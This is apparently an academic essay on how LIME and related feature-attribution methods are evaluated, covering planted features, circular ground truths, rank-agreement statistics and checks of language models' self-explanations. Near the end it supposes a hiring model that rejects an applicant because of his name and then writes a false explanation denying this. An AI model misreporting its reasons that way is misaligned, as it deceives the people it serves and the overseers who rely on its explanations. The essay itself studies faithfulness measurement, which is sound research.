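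Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, planted a more precise rule. They picked two words at random, found all training reviews that contained both, and gave them all whichever label, positive or negative, had been rarer among them. They did this with film, phone and book reviews, trained five types of classifier, and accepted a classifier only if it followed the rule in at least 90% of the relevant test cases. They then measured how often each explainer put the two planted words among its top one to five features for reviews whose label the rule had changed.

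The results depended on the type of model. On logistic regressions, the explainers did not differ significantly. On decision trees, LIME and SHAP did better than a greedy method that removes the words with the largest effect. But on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the greedy method was usually the best or among the best. This surprised Sippy and colleagues, because the planted rule depends on two words together and the greedy method ignores interactions.

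The rule may have favoured the greedy method. The classifier needs both words, so removing either one from the full review stops the rule from applying, and the greedy method gives each word full credit. LIME averages over incomplete reviews, and only about a third of its text perturbations keep both words. In the rest, the rule doesn't apply and the classifier relies on the ordinary words of praise or complaint, which can then outrank the planted ones. If the rule had required only one of the two words, LIME might well have done better. This can't be the whole explanation, because the greedy method would then have done well on decision trees too.

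With planted features, unlike with transparent models, a classifier can follow the rule without using the chosen words if other words nearly always appear alongside them. An explainer that correctly named the substitute would then lose points. In the film reviews, the most strongly correlated pair of words had a correlation of 0.62. Sippy and colleagues repeated the test with five random rules for each combination of dataset and classifier, and recommend using the scores only to compare explainers. For two perfectly correlated words, they put the chance of wrongly favouring one explainer over another at 1/4 per rule, so the chance of doing so in all five is 1/1,024. This assumes that each explainer is equally likely to name either word, and repetition won't correct a systematic preference.

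Carmichael and Scheirer describe a related procedure, in which researchers modify certain features and treat them as the right answer if they make the model more accurate. The gain in accuracy shows that the model uses these features on at least some inputs, but not how much each one contributed to a particular prediction.

### What generated the label and what the model uses

The problem of substitute features is more general. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that generated the label from those that influence the model's output. They argue that an explanation should describe the second set, even if the model relies on misleading correlations.

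Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset in which features A and B determine the label, C is correlated with A, and D is correlated with B. A model could be very accurate using only C and D. An explanation that listed C and D would be correct for that model but would not match the rule that generated the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule this out in their synthetic data by making the features independent and dividing the cases into well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features. They give a proof that the most accurate model on such data must use the intended features in each cluster. But a trained model may fall short of the best possible accuracy. Their logistic regression classified 81.8% of test cases correctly, while a neural network reached 90.3%. A logistic regression also has only one set of coefficients, so it can't use different features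 in each cluster. For their published scores, they compared LIME with the regression's own coefficients, which avoids this problem.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the right answer from the model's behaviour instead. They extend a method based on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. A researcher can remove a wing and generate a complete picture of a bird without one, so there is no grey patch to confuse the model. The true importance of part $j$ is the resulting change in the output:

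$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up the part. They apply the same idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. They also criticise an earlier synthetic benchmark designed specifically for LIME, because it assumed that LIME's explanations were correct.

The method settles the choice of reference value, but $g_j$ is a leave-one-out score, so LIME would lose points for any interaction, even with unlimited perturbations. In the three-part example, its limit scores with a wide kernel would reach a cosine similarity of only 0.90 with the "true" importance. If a complaint contains both "refund" and "broken" and either word is enough for the prediction, the credit LIME gives them would count as an error. Even in a carefully controlled experiment, then, the exact reference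 scores can measure something different from what the tested explanation estimates.

### Who is to blame for a mismatch

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this difficulty the blame problem, which arises when an explanation does badly in a test and nobody can tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. He argues that it affects tests that remove features, tests with synthetic data, tests that randomise the model and comparisons with human judgement. Only tests on transparent models avoid it, because the researcher can see what the model did.

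Akhavan Rahnama's example is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose LIME gives high scores to the bird's body, and a tester hides the body to see whether the prediction changes. The network still predicts a bird, so the tester concludes that LIME was wrong. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the fault lies instead with the network, because its prediction for the damaged picture is unreliable.

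This is convincing if the damaged picture is so unlike real photographs that the network's output gives no information about the original prediction. But if the network really does recognise the bird from the branch it sits on, an explanation that highlights only the body is wrong, because LIME is supposed to describe what the network does, including its reliance on irrelevant cues. The tester could distinguish these cases by replacing the body with natural-looking background and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

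Akhavan Rahnama considers the explainer and the model as causes of low agreement with the known answer, but the similarity measure can also produce it. On OpenXAI's synthetic data, the same LIME scores reached 0.433 on exact positions and 0.973 on rank correlation. The model was a logistic regression with known coefficients, so it could not have caused the low result.

For a small transparent model, a researcher can separate most of these causes by computing LIME's limit scores exactly. If a run's scores are far from the limit scores, the run needs more perturbations. If they are close to the limit scores but far from the right answer, either the settings are unsuitable or the right answer measures a different quantity from LIME's scores. If the scores are close to the right answer by one measure but far by another, the researcher should check what each measure penalises before concluding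 that LIME is at fault.

### From simple models to black boxes

Akhavan Rahnama concludes that transparent models provide the more reasonable test, but notes that they also have limitations. The obvious one is that people can understand a logistic regression without LIME. Sippy and colleagues object that results on such models may not carry over to the black-box models that people need LIME to explain.

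Success on a linear model is particularly weak evidence, because LIME explains every model by fitting a linear one. When a model is linear in LIME's features, the surrogate can match it exactly. The scores LIME converges to as the sample grows are then the same at every kernel width, so the test can't show whether the width was a good choice. The test also leaves out cases where effects cancel, features matter only together, or the surrogate misses the prediction. A good result is useful for confirming that the code works and the sample was large enough, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a linear summary suits a deep network.

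The 2016 recall test on decision trees is better evidence than agreement with regression coefficients, because trees can contain interactions. It supports the claim that LIME's list usually includes the words that a small tree uses, but it doesn't justify using LIME's weights to decide which of those words mattered most. LIME would fail even a recall test with a wide kernel if the tree followed the "not bad" rule from earlier, because both words have a limit score of 0.

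Failures on simple models seem especially serious. Carmichael and Scheirer (in the 2023 version) argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes, because typical neural networks contain more interactions, and more complicated ones, than the models they tested. In their experiments with random formulas, every explainer's errors grew as interactions became more numerous and involved more features. They accept that their test can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

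This argument is sound when the failure has a cause that black boxes share, such as sensitivity to interactions. A mismatch in units or a missing constant in the contributions is a problem with the comparison and has no bearing on how LIME would do on a deep network. Models also don't fall on a single scale of simplicity. In Carmichael and Scheirer's own results, LIME did much better on neural networks than on GAMs for all three datasets where they tried both, although GAMs are usually considered simpler. Trees can also be harder for LIME than smooth networks. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so if LIME adds very little noise to the input, the output may not change at all, and LIME would then give every feature a score of 0. A smooth network with nearly the same predictions could still get informative scores.

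A researcher who wants to use LIME as a standard for a particular black box would learn more by testing it on a similar model. They could plant a feature in the training data, train the same kind of network, and run LIME with the settings they intend to use later. Scoring the planted answer against LIME's output would then show roughly how high a correct explanation would score. That figure was 0.82 for the top features of a logistic regression on OpenXAI's synthetic data, but for a deep network it is unknown without such a test.

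## What agreement or disagreement with LIME shows

Researchers who plant a feature in the training data can find out how high a correct explanation would score against LIME. Most who use LIME as a standard skip this step, so they have only a measure of agreement, such as a rank correlation of 0.4 between LIME's scores and the explanation under test. Premise 4 requires that this number separate right explanations from wrong ones. Researchers can't tell from the number alone whether it does, because that depends on how accurate LIME is and on whether LIME and the explanation make the same mistakes.

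### How agreement became a test

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights show which words a text model based its prediction on. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores, not with LIME. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Over 12 tasks, the average Kendall's tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 for attention and leave-one-out scores. They took these low correlations as evidence that attention is not explanation.

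Jain and Wallace chose gradients and leave-one-out scores because it is clear what each one measures, but warned that neither is enough to interpret a neural network. The two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Readers need this comparison to judge whether a tau of 0.3 is low.

On a simpler model that processes each word separately and then averages the results using the attention weights, tau between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of this rise comes from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so in the simpler model a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for how strongly the output responds to that word. Two lists that share a factor tend to correlate whether or not either is a good explanation.

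In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) call this kind of test "agreement as evaluation". They list several later papers that changed the attention mechanism and presented higher agreement with methods such as Integrated Gradients as evidence that their explanations were better. Wu and Mooney used LIME in the same way in 2018, and other researchers did so later.

In *Bounded logit attention*, Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) gave image classifiers a module that learns which positions in a 7-by-7 grid the classifier should use. They considered the module faithful by construction to the classifier it is built into, but wanted to know whether it also explained the original classifier without the module. To test this, they ran LIME on the original classifier with 1,000 random patterns of hidden patches and computed Spearman's rho between LIME's scores for the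 49 positions and the module's weights. They did the same for CAM, an older method that also scores positions in the grid.

| Dataset | LIME and CAM | LIME and the new module |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 120 dog breeds | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 200 bird species | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Baumhauer and colleagues concluded that their method was about as faithful as CAM on the first two datasets and considerably more faithful on the third. The numbers show that it was closer to LIME than CAM was on the third. They treat this as evidence of faithfulness because LIME was "designed for local faithfulness", but that phrase describes only what LIME's inventors intended.

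Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, used LIME to check rules rather than scores. Their method searches a classifier's training data for phrases that push it towards one label, such as "because he's" for negative film reviews. It selects phrases that correlate with a prediction, then keeps those that usually lead to that prediction when placed in neutral contexts. To test whether the rules were faithful, they measured how highly LIME ranked a rule's words in the reviews where the rule applied. The measure adds up LIME's scores for the rule's words that are among LIME's top $k$, giving less weight to lower-ranked words, and divides by the highest total those words could reach.

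In the worked example, LIME gives the words a, b and c scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A rule with a and b gets 0.89, even though a has the lowest LIME score. The worst possible two-word rule, a and c, still gets 0.54. This minimum would be lower in a long review, where arbitrary words seldom reach the top ranks, but the actual results of 0.84 to 0.91 are hard to interpret without knowing what it is.

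Comparing the rules before and after the check in neutral contexts is more informative, because that check is supposed to remove phrases that correlate with a prediction without causing it. Agreement with LIME went from 0.923 to 0.913 on film reviews, from 0.836 to 0.839 on single sentences and from 0.885 to 0.902 on reading-comprehension questions. Either the check removed few bad rules or agreement with LIME can't be used to distinguish phrases that cause a prediction from phrases that only correlate with it. Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers question the quality of LIME's explanations, but say that it balances speed and faithfulness well. They also tested their method without LIME, by planting nonsense phrases in the training data and checking whether the method found them.

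### A ground truth confirmed by LIME

The circularity of using LIME as a standard is clearest in a benchmark for image explanations. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) generated simple pictures with up to two each of circles, squares and crosses. A formula computes each picture's label from the number of each shape, for example with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 for the three types. They argue that a network that predicts these labels accurately must have learned the weights, so a map that colours each shape by its weight is the ground truth for explaining the network.

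To confirm this, they needed explanations to compare with the map, and they chose LIME for three reasons. They inferred from its more than 5,000 citations that it had been thoroughly tested, so its weaknesses were probably known. It treats the model as a whole. It could also reach high fidelity, their word for faithfulness, on these pictures. Each picture contains at most six shapes, so there are at most $2^6=64$ ways of hiding some of them, and they modified LIME to use every one, which removes sampling noise.

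The first experiment was meant to establish LIME's fidelity. As LIME used more of the 64 versions, its scores came closer to the proposed ground truth, and the researchers concluded that LIME with all 64 was highly faithful. In the second and third experiments, they compared the proposed ground truth with this version of LIME, which they chose for its high fidelity, "as demonstrated in the first experiment". They found the two very similar and concluded that the ground truth was correct. This reasoning is circular because it uses the ground truth to validate LIME and then uses LIME to validate the ground truth. If both were wrong in the same way, all three experiments would have come out the same.

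Some of the agreement is nonetheless good evidence, for reasons that don't depend on LIME's reputation. In the second experiment, the model was the labelling formula itself, which anyone can read. When the formula is a weighted sum, hiding a given shape always lowers the output by the same amount, so LIME's scores must be proportional to the weights. The third experiment used a trained network. A picture with one shape hidden looks like another picture from the same dataset, as long as the replacement matches the plain background, and the network was accurate on such pictures. Its outputs on the 64 versions should therefore be close to the formula's, and LIME's scores for the two should be close as well. The agreement in this experiment adds little to what the network's accuracy already showed.

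The circular reasoning matters most where LIME and the ground truth disagreed, because if agreement confirms the ground truth and disagreement counts against LIME, no result could have shown the ground truth to be wrong. One labelling formula outputs 1 if the count of the first shape minus half the count of the second is at least zero. For a picture that contains only the first shape, the output is 1 whichever shapes LIME hides, so every LIME score is 0, while the ground truth still assigns importance to the shapes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noticed that the worst results came from pictures where hiding everything left the output unchanged, and they blamed the limitations of hiding parts of a picture. But no shape affects the output in such a picture, so LIME's zeros are arguably the better answer.

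In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover described the approach as validated and used it to compare 13 explanation methods on pictures with textured backgrounds, aiming to identify low-fidelity methods so that researchers could stop using them. Methods that trace the output back through the network did better than methods that hide parts of the input, as LIME does. The ground truth's validation had depended on LIME's fidelity, yet LIME's group scored worse against it. The two results are compatible because the validation used a version of LIME that hid whole shapes and tried every combination, while the later comparison used every method's default settings. High fidelity was therefore shown only for that unusual version of LIME.

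### Accepted methods compared with each other

If agreement with established methods is a fair test of attention, the established methods should also agree with one another. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended their 2021 study of this question. They explained 500 test inputs from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three in which the model compares a pair of sentences. They ran LIME with 1,000 perturbations per input, treating each word or word fragment as a feature to mask. They compared its scores with those from attention, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores each feature by how far the network's internal signals differ from those for a reference input. The models were the BiLSTM that Jain and Wallace had used and DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The table gives the average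 Kendall's tau between LIME and each of the other methods.

| Dataset | DistilBERT: Integrated Gradients | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: attention | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | BiLSTM: DeepLIFT | BiLSTM: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| SST-2 review sentences | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
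| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, LIME agrees much better with the two gradient-based methods than with attention, as one would expect from Jain and Wallace's argument. But for DistilBERT, attention agrees with LIME better than DeepLIFT does on all five datasets, and better than Integrated Gradients does on three. A researcher who used LIME as ground truth would have to conclude that attention explains DistilBERT at least as well as DeepLIFT, which was designed to explain networks.

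Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop evaluating attention by rank correlation with other methods. They argue that nobody can expect attention to correlate with methods that don't correlate with one another, and that many different rankings may be equally faithful. The second argument is convincing, since two exact methods can give different scores for a fully known model. The first is weaker, because the methods would also show low agreement if one of them were right and the others wrong. Neely and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that someone who trusts the test would draw this conclusion, but they reject it without showing that it is false.

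The 2022 paper suggests trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition. That would measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### Most of a long ranking concerns unimportant words

A tau near 0.1 looks like almost complete disagreement, but it can occur when two methods agree on everything that matters. Suppose a review has 100 words, of which five influence the prediction. Two methods rank these five first, in the same order, and order the other 95 at random because their scores are all close to zero. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 4,465 consist of two unimportant words, and on these the methods agree only by chance. The expected tau is therefore

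$$\tau=\frac{4950-4465}{4950}\approx 0.10$$

which is about what Neely and colleagues found between LIME and Integrated Gradients for DistilBERT's film reviews. With 20 words and three important ones, the same calculation gives 0.28.

The average can't rule out that the methods agreed on the important words, but it doesn't show that they did. In one example from Neely and colleagues, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" in a sentence from a film review, yet the average tau between the methods was 0.01.

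Comparing only the top few features removes the unimportant pairs, but someone must choose how many features to keep. Krishna, Han and colleagues varied that number in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and still found widespread disagreement. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the share of top features that two methods ranked in the same position fell as the list grew.

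Other measures overstate agreement. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compares attention weights with gradient-based importance on 10,000 images. For most of them, Kendall's tau was about 0.05 while the cosine similarity was above 0.7. That cosine similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because almost any two lists of positive numbers score high on this measure. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The same explanation could therefore pass or fail depending on the measure a researcher chooses, so researchers should report what random scores would get on the measure they use.

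### Noise lowers the score of a perfect explanation

When an explanation is compared with a single LIME run, sampling noise counts against it. Suppose an explanation lists LIME's limit scores exactly. A run returns the limit scores plus noise. If the limit scores vary between features with variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $e^2$, two separate runs correlate with each other at

$$r=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

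and the perfect explanation correlates with one run at $\sqrt r$. If two runs correlate at 0.64, even a perfect explanation gets only 0.8 on average. Running LIME twice is enough to estimate this ceiling for ordinary correlations, and dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt r$ roughly corrects for the noise.

For the image module of Baumhauer and colleagues, LIME used 1,000 perturbations to score 49 patches. By the earlier formula for the ratio of scores to noise, the ceiling on correlations with LIME's scores would be about 0.98 if LIME's surrogate captured half of the variation in the classifier's output, and about 0.83 if it captured a tenth. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain correlations below 0.5.

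Noise can't fully explain the low agreement on DistilBERT either. The IMDb reviews were much longer than the SST-2 sentences, so LIME had far fewer perturbations per word. Its agreement with Integrated Gradients was lower on IMDb than on SST-2 for DistilBERT, but higher for the BiLSTM with the same number of perturbations. The methods still disagreed after Krishna and colleagues removed most of the noise, either by adding samples until the explanations stopped changing or by using far more samples than other researchers had recommended.

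### What a correlation with LIME implies about the truth

Even without noise, a correlation with LIME is only indirectly related to faithfulness. Let $a$ be the correlation between an explanation and LIME's scores, and let $b$ be the correlation between LIME's scores and the true importance of the features, assuming that someone has defined it. The correlation $c$ between the explanation and the truth must satisfy

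$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; c\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

This follows from treating each list of scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. After subtracting each list's average, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and a correlation of 0.8 is about 37. If the explanation is 60 degrees from LIME and LIME is 37 degrees from the truth, the explanation can be as close to the truth as 23 degrees (a correlation of 0.92), when both are on the same side of LIME, or as far away as 97 degrees (−0.12), when they are on opposite sides. An explanation that correlates at 0.5 with a fairly accurate LIME could therefore be more accurate than LIME or slightly worse than random.

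Where $c$ falls in this range depends on how LIME's errors relate to the explanation's errors. If they are unrelated, then $a=bc$, so $c$ is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63. If the explanation matches the truth only through what it shares with LIME, then $c=ab=0.4$. If the explanation mostly reproduces LIME's errors, $c$ can be close to zero or below.

The correlation between the explanation and the truth is certain to be positive only if both known correlations are positive and $a^2+b^2>1$. With $b=0.8$, this requires $a$ to be above 0.6. The highest correlation that Baumhauer and colleagues report for their module is 0.47, so LIME's scores would have to correlate with the truth at more than 0.88 to guarantee even a positive result. (The formula also holds for Spearman's rho, which is an ordinary correlation between ranks, and for averages over many inputs.)

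The conclusion about bird species relied on the module's higher correlation with LIME, 0.37 against 0.08 for CAM. If LIME's correlation with the truth was 0.8, the module's could be from −0.26 to 0.85 and CAM's from −0.53 to 0.66, so CAM could be the more faithful of the two. The module is still more likely to be the more faithful one, unless something makes LIME's errors resemble the module's more than CAM's. Nobody has checked whether that is the case.

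For Kendall's tau, the range is narrower. Two rankings put some share of the feature pairs in opposite orders, and for the explanation and the truth this share can't exceed the sum of the shares for explanation and LIME and for LIME and truth. It also can't be smaller than the difference between them. In terms of tau,

$$|a+b|-1\;\le\; c\;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

With taus of 0.5 and 0.8, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. This is narrower than the range for ordinary correlations of the same size, because a tau of 0.8 indicates much closer agreement than an ordinary correlation of 0.8.

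Low agreement with LIME can be strong evidence against an explanation, provided LIME is accurate. For DistilBERT on film reviews, Integrated Gradients has a tau of 0.11 with LIME. If LIME's tau with the truth were 0.8, Integrated Gradients' tau with the truth could be at most 0.31. If LIME's were only 0.3, Integrated Gradients' could be as high as 0.81. So a researcher who calls an explanation unfaithful because of its low tau with LIME is also claiming that LIME's own tau with the truth is high, and that claim lacks evidence for deep networks.

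### Agreement from shared errors

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, news text and photographs. On news text, LIME's average rank correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6. On photographs, LIME's rank correlation with KernelSHAP was 0.90, and the two shared 95% of their top regions. The pixel-by-pixel correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was only 0.001.

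The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP in these numbers may come from a shared error, so it doesn't confirm either method. Both methods fit a weighted regression to the network's outputs on pictures with hidden regions. If the network produces strange outputs when a large area is blank, both regressions use those outputs and overrate the hidden region.

The three-part model from earlier needs part 1 together with part 2 or part 3. If the replacement for a hidden part happens to look like part 1, LIME's limit scores for the three parts are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and so are the Shapley values computed with the same replacement. The two methods correlate perfectly, but both give no credit to part 1, the only necessary part.

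The choice of regions may also have raised the agreement. Krishna and colleagues used ready-made maps that divide each photograph into objects and background. When a picture has only two regions, LIME's limit scores with equal weights are identical to the Shapley values for any network, because both average the effect of hiding a region when the other is visible and when the other is hidden. They begin to differ with three regions. If many of the maps had few regions, this arithmetic would make a high correlation likely.

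Such agreement guarantees little about whether an explanation is correct. KernelSHAP's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with LIME's, but if LIME's correlation with the truth on these photographs were 0.5, the formula for correlations would allow KernelSHAP's correlation with the truth to be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

Explanation methods for text also share errors. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues in which both LIME and SHAP tended to rank a word that contributed nothing to the prediction as the most relevant. Comparing the two methods would not have exposed this shared mistake. In their own data, Neely and colleagues found high correlations between Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP built on it, up to 0.97 on the BiLSTM. They left such pairs out of their averages because the algorithms' similarity biases the result.

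### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two explanation methods is much stronger evidence when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose an input has 20 features and two methods each independently find the most important one half the time. When either is wrong, it picks one of the other 19 at random. Both are right in 25% of cases, and both pick the same wrong feature in only about 1.3%, so when they name the same feature, it is the right one about 95% of the time.

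If the two methods always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are right half the time, so their agreement adds nothing. Real pairs of methods lie in between. LIME and a gradient method probably share fewer errors than LIME and KernelSHAP, since gradient methods don't hide regions or fit a regression. A moderate correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients can therefore be better evidence than a correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP. Researchers can't tell from the scores how much the errors overlap, so those who rely on agreement should explain why the errors would differ.

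In the same example, if the two methods name different features, each has a 34% chance of being right, and there is a 32% chance that both are wrong. Disagreement should lower a researcher's confidence in LIME as much as in the explanation under test.

Disagreement with LIME can also show what to investigate. For the classifier that flags a complaint containing "refund" or "broken", LIME gives each word 0.5 in a message with both, but each word's leave-one-out score is 0. Together, the scores suggest that either word is enough to flag the message, which neither set would show alone. Similarly, a large difference between LIME and KernelSHAP after enough perturbations points to interactions between features.

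This kind of follow-up seems to be rare. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate study, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

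Some researchers treat disagreement between explanation methods as a defect to reduce. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) found that LIME, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based version of SHAP and attention disagreed about which sentences of a news article had shaped a machine-written summary. They reduced the disagreement significantly by dividing each article into segments by topic and explaining a separate summary of each segment, and they take this as an improvement in reliability.

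But a shorter list makes agreement on the top features easier. Two methods that each pick three sentences at random share 15% of their picks on average in an article of 20 sentences, and 60% in a segment of five. Aswani and Shetty also used rank correlations, which chance doesn't raise in this way. However, each segment has its own summary, so the methods are explaining different outputs from before. They may agree more because the new task is easier to explain, in which case their agreement doesn't show whether any of them was right about the original summary.

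## Checking a language model's own explanations with LIME

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the model will write a few sentences of reasons. These self-explanations are quick to produce and easy to read, but the model generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe what the answer depended on. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but a gap remained between the reasoning people perceived and the reasoning the models used. To measure that gap, researchers need a standard to compare self-explanations against, and some have used LIME.

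The simplest design compares the words a model gives as its reasons with the words LIME ranks highest. If a model classifies a review as negative and cites "dull" and "overlong", the researcher runs LIME on the classification and checks whether LIME's top words include those two. In this design, at least, both explanations are about input words. A match is evidence that the model's explanation is faithful only if the four premises set out earlier hold.

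A researcher can also run LIME once on the answer and once on the explanation, then compare the scores. This measures whether the input words that made the answer likely also made the explanation likely, a property called self-consistency. The comparison does not take the explanation's content into account.

The researcher can instead treat LIME as a competing explanation. Both LIME and the self-explanation rank the input words, and the researcher uses a separate test, such as deleting the top-ranked words, to decide which ranking is better. LIME's errors then lower LIME's score rather than the model's, but the comparison is only as reliable as the test.

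### ChatGPT's own word scores

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, compared the words that different explanations picked out and also tested the explanation methods against each other. They had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews and score every word from −1 to 1, either before or after the classification. They computed LIME and leave-one-out scores with the same instructions, because changing the instructions in effect creates a different model.

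Huang and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT's probabilities, so they applied LIME to the confidence that ChatGPT wrote in its answer, such as 0.8. They were therefore comparing LIME's explanation of one self-report with another self-report, ChatGPT's own word scores. When ChatGPT scored the words first, it wrote new scores for every perturbed sentence and based its classification on them. In that case, LIME's scores include the effect of a missing word on ChatGPT's explanation.

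The table shows how much ChatGPT's confidence fell when Huang and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked words (a bigger fall is better) and when they kept only those words (a smaller fall is better).

| Method | Scores first: top words removed | Scores first: only top words kept | Answer first: top words removed | Answer first: only top words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
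| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the self-explanations did about as well as LIME and could replace it with less computation. How well they compare depends on the measure. In a follow-up that compared short lists of top words, removing LIME's words lowered confidence by 0.17 and 0.18 in the two set-ups, while removing ChatGPT's highest-scored words lowered it by only 0.11 in both.

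Another of their measures shows how little the comparison could detect. It correlates a method's scores with the change in output when each word is deleted. Leave-one-out scores are that change, so they should do best by far, yet they got 0.00 and −0.02. Deleting a single word seldom changed ChatGPT's stated confidence, so most words tied and were ordered at random. A low score on this measure is therefore no evidence against a self-explanation.

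All the methods disagreed strongly with one another. Some of this was unavoidable because ChatGPT used few distinct scores, on average 2.72 per sentence when it scored the words first. In one sentence of 18 words and punctuation marks, it gave 11 of them a score of 0 and five a score of 0.5, so 65 of the 153 pairs were tied. If LIME's list has no ties, Kendall's tau as defined earlier can't exceed 88/153 ≈ 0.58, even if ChatGPT orders every other pair as LIME does.

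Asking ChatGPT for an explanation changed the behaviour that the explanation was supposed to describe. ChatGPT classified 92% of sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, while the answer-first classifier was right on 88% and the words-first one on 85%.

### Attributions for the answer and for the explanation

Comparing words fails when a self-explanation is ordinary prose with no scores in it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing how the input contributes to the answer with how it contributes to the explanation. Its measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values and takes more than four minutes per example. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Shapley values with LIME to work on a much larger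 scale, and introduces the resulting Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

They used two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model picked an answer and then wrote five explanations, which differed because the model sampled its words at random. LIME needs a single number to explain, so Admoni and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole text $y$ given the prompt $x$:

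$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t)$$

where $P(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token (word or word fragment) at position $t$. LIME replaced random tokens of the question with a padding token, recorded how the score changed over 500 perturbations, and returned one attribution for the answer and one for each explanation. Self-consistency is the Spearman correlation between the answer's list and an explanation's list. In the table, "worst" and "best" are the averages of the lowest and highest of the five correlations for each question.

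| Questions | 8B: worst | 8B: mean | 8B: best | 3B: worst | 3B: mean | 3B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| CODAH (common sense) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Admoni and colleagues report more than 23,000 decisions and 116,000 explanations. The datasets they list total 21,445 questions, which would give about 42,900 decisions with two models, so it's unclear what the 23,000 figure covers.

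They say self-consistency isn't the same as faithfulness but is widely seen as a precondition for it. I doubt that self-consistency, as measured here, is even a precondition. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant because of his name, Jamal, and then writes "Jamal's name played no part in my decision." The model would be very unlikely to write that sentence if the name weren't in the prompt. LIME therefore gives the name a high score for both the rejection and the explanation, so the false explanation looks self-consistent.

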